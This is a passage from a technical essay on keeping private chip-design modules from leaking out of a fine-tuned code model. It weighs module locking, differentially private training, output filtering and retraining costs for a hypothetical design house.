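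ASSURE also failed on between 132 and 170 modules, depending on the strategy, and the group trained on those modules without locking them. The group's counts of locked and unlocked modules add up to 683, not 703. Wang and colleagues say the failures occurred because some modules were too complex for a program that ASSURE relies on. A firm's complex modules are often its valuable ones.

Locking lowered quality scores by an average of 10.81 points for the best model and 6.77 for the other. The private modules had raised the best model's scores by 8.0 points, averaged over the four numbers of tries reported. If the 10.81 is an average over the same four, locking lowered the scores by more than the designs had raised them, and the firm would have done better to leave the designs out. But this quality test gives higher scores to code that resembles the private modules, so any defence that works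 will lower the score. A test on unrelated circuits would show how much coding skill the model lost.

### Private fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving fine-tuning as future work, and Shi and colleagues recommend it for sensitive data. The standard form, differentially private training, limits how much any one example can change the model. At each step, the program computes the update from each example separately and shortens any that is longer than a limit $C$. It adds them up and then adds random noise in proportion to $C$:

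$$\text{update}=\frac1b\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{b}\text{clip}_C(g_i)+\text{noise}\Bigr),\qquad \text{noise}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)$$

Here $g_i$ is the update from example $i$, $b$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. One module can shift the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a shift of that size.

The result is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee like the one for certified unlearning, except that it compares training with and without the example. Suppose a model that never saw a module would reproduce it with probability 1 in 10,000. A model trained on it would then reproduce it with probability at most 2.7 in 10,000 plus $\delta$ if $\varepsilon=1$, but the limit rises to about 30% plus $\delta$ if $\varepsilon=8$.

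The guarantee covers one example, but a design is seldom a single example. It may appear as several versions of a module, a testbench and a specification. If ten examples carry the same secret, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to

$$\varepsilon_{10}=10\,\varepsilon,\qquad \delta_{10}=10\,e^{9\varepsilon}\,\delta.$$

Starting from $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this gives $\varepsilon=10$ and $\delta=0.81$, which is practically no protection.

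The firm can instead treat a whole project as one example and limit its combined update to $C$. A batch of 100 modules from ten projects then adds up to at most $10C$ instead of $100C$, under the same noise. With only a few dozen projects, the model may learn little. This difficulty is inherent to differential privacy, which lets a model learn what many projects have in common but not what only one contains, such as most trade secrets.

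Private training could still help teach a model the house style. It would probably work better with an adapter than with the full model, since the noise would affect millions of weights instead of billions. None of the hardware unlearning or leakage studies discussed here has tested it.

### Filtering the output

A filter compares every generated module with the private library and blocks close matches before the user sees them. Comparing fingerprints of the code structure is fast. Formal equivalence checking is slower, so the firm could run it only on library modules with similar ports.

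Each test misses the same copies here as it does in leakage testing, such as circuits rewritten as individual gates or with their registers moved. Neither helps if the user asks for an explanation in English, a translation into another design language, or the design one pipeline stage at a time. A filter on the firm's server also can't block output from weights that customers run themselves.

A strict filter also blocks legitimate work. Models that had never seen the private modules in *VeriLeaky* still matched about 200 of them, and a filter with the same 80% rule would block many of those answers. Each refusal also reveals that the library contains something similar, so a competitor could submit its own guess at a circuit, ask the model to repeat it, and see whether the filter blocks the answer.

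To keep filtering out a customer's withdrawn design, the firm has to keep a copy of the design it promised to delete. Keeping only fingerprints of the design is less objectionable, but then the filter catches only near copies.

### A design house with 700 modules

The table covers a hypothetical design house with 700 modules from 20 projects, a public data set like RTLCoder, and six removal requests a year. The company runs an 8-billion-weight model on its own servers for its engineers and outside customers. The table uses the token estimate above, which leaves out testing and assumes that training runs as efficiently as pre-training did.

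| How the designs are stored | Training repeated for each removal | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| In the pre-training data | Everything | 1,460,000 |
| Fine-tuned together with the public data | Public data and remaining modules | about 17 |
| Fine-tuned after a saved public checkpoint | Remaining modules | under 1 |
| One adapter per project | None, unless another project contains a copy | 0 |
| Searchable store | None | 0 |

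The firm has little reason to edit its model when retraining takes so little compute. Repeating the full fine-tuning run six times a year takes about 100 GPU hours, or 1,000 if the estimate is ten times too low. Testing an approximate method properly would take more, because the relearning test described earlier needs 15 fine-tuning runs at a single learning rate, as many as the firm would need for two and a half years of removal requests.

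For its engineers, the firm should use the searchable store, with access by project. For customers, it should keep its most valuable private modules out of any model that outsiders can query, because removal doesn't undo a leak and the private modules improved the model only modestly. It can fine-tune on the rest together with the public data. Fine-tuning from the public checkpoint instead would save 16 hours per removal request, but that isn't worth the risk that later training overwrites earlier skills. The public checkpoint is still useful as the clean model for leakage tests.

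The firm also needs project records that link each module to its owner, its testbenches and documents, and its near copies. When a removal request arrives, the firm deletes everything the records link to that design, repeats the fine-tuning and reruns its quality tests. Until the new model is ready, a filter can block the withdrawn design. Afterwards the firm deletes the old weights, their backups and checkpoints, and any training data generated by the old model.

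The choice would be different if the firm had added the designs in a training stage like ChipNeMo's, which took 20,500 GPU hours. Repeating that stage six times a year would take 123,000 GPU hours, so the firm would do better to use adapters, or to group removal requests and retrain once a year. It could use approximate unlearning in the meantime, but shouldn't tell the owner that the design is gone until the retraining is done.

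All of this assumes that the firm holds every copy of the weights. If it has shipped the model to customers, retraining produces a clean replacement but doesn't change the copies they already have, so the licence has to require customers to delete those copies.
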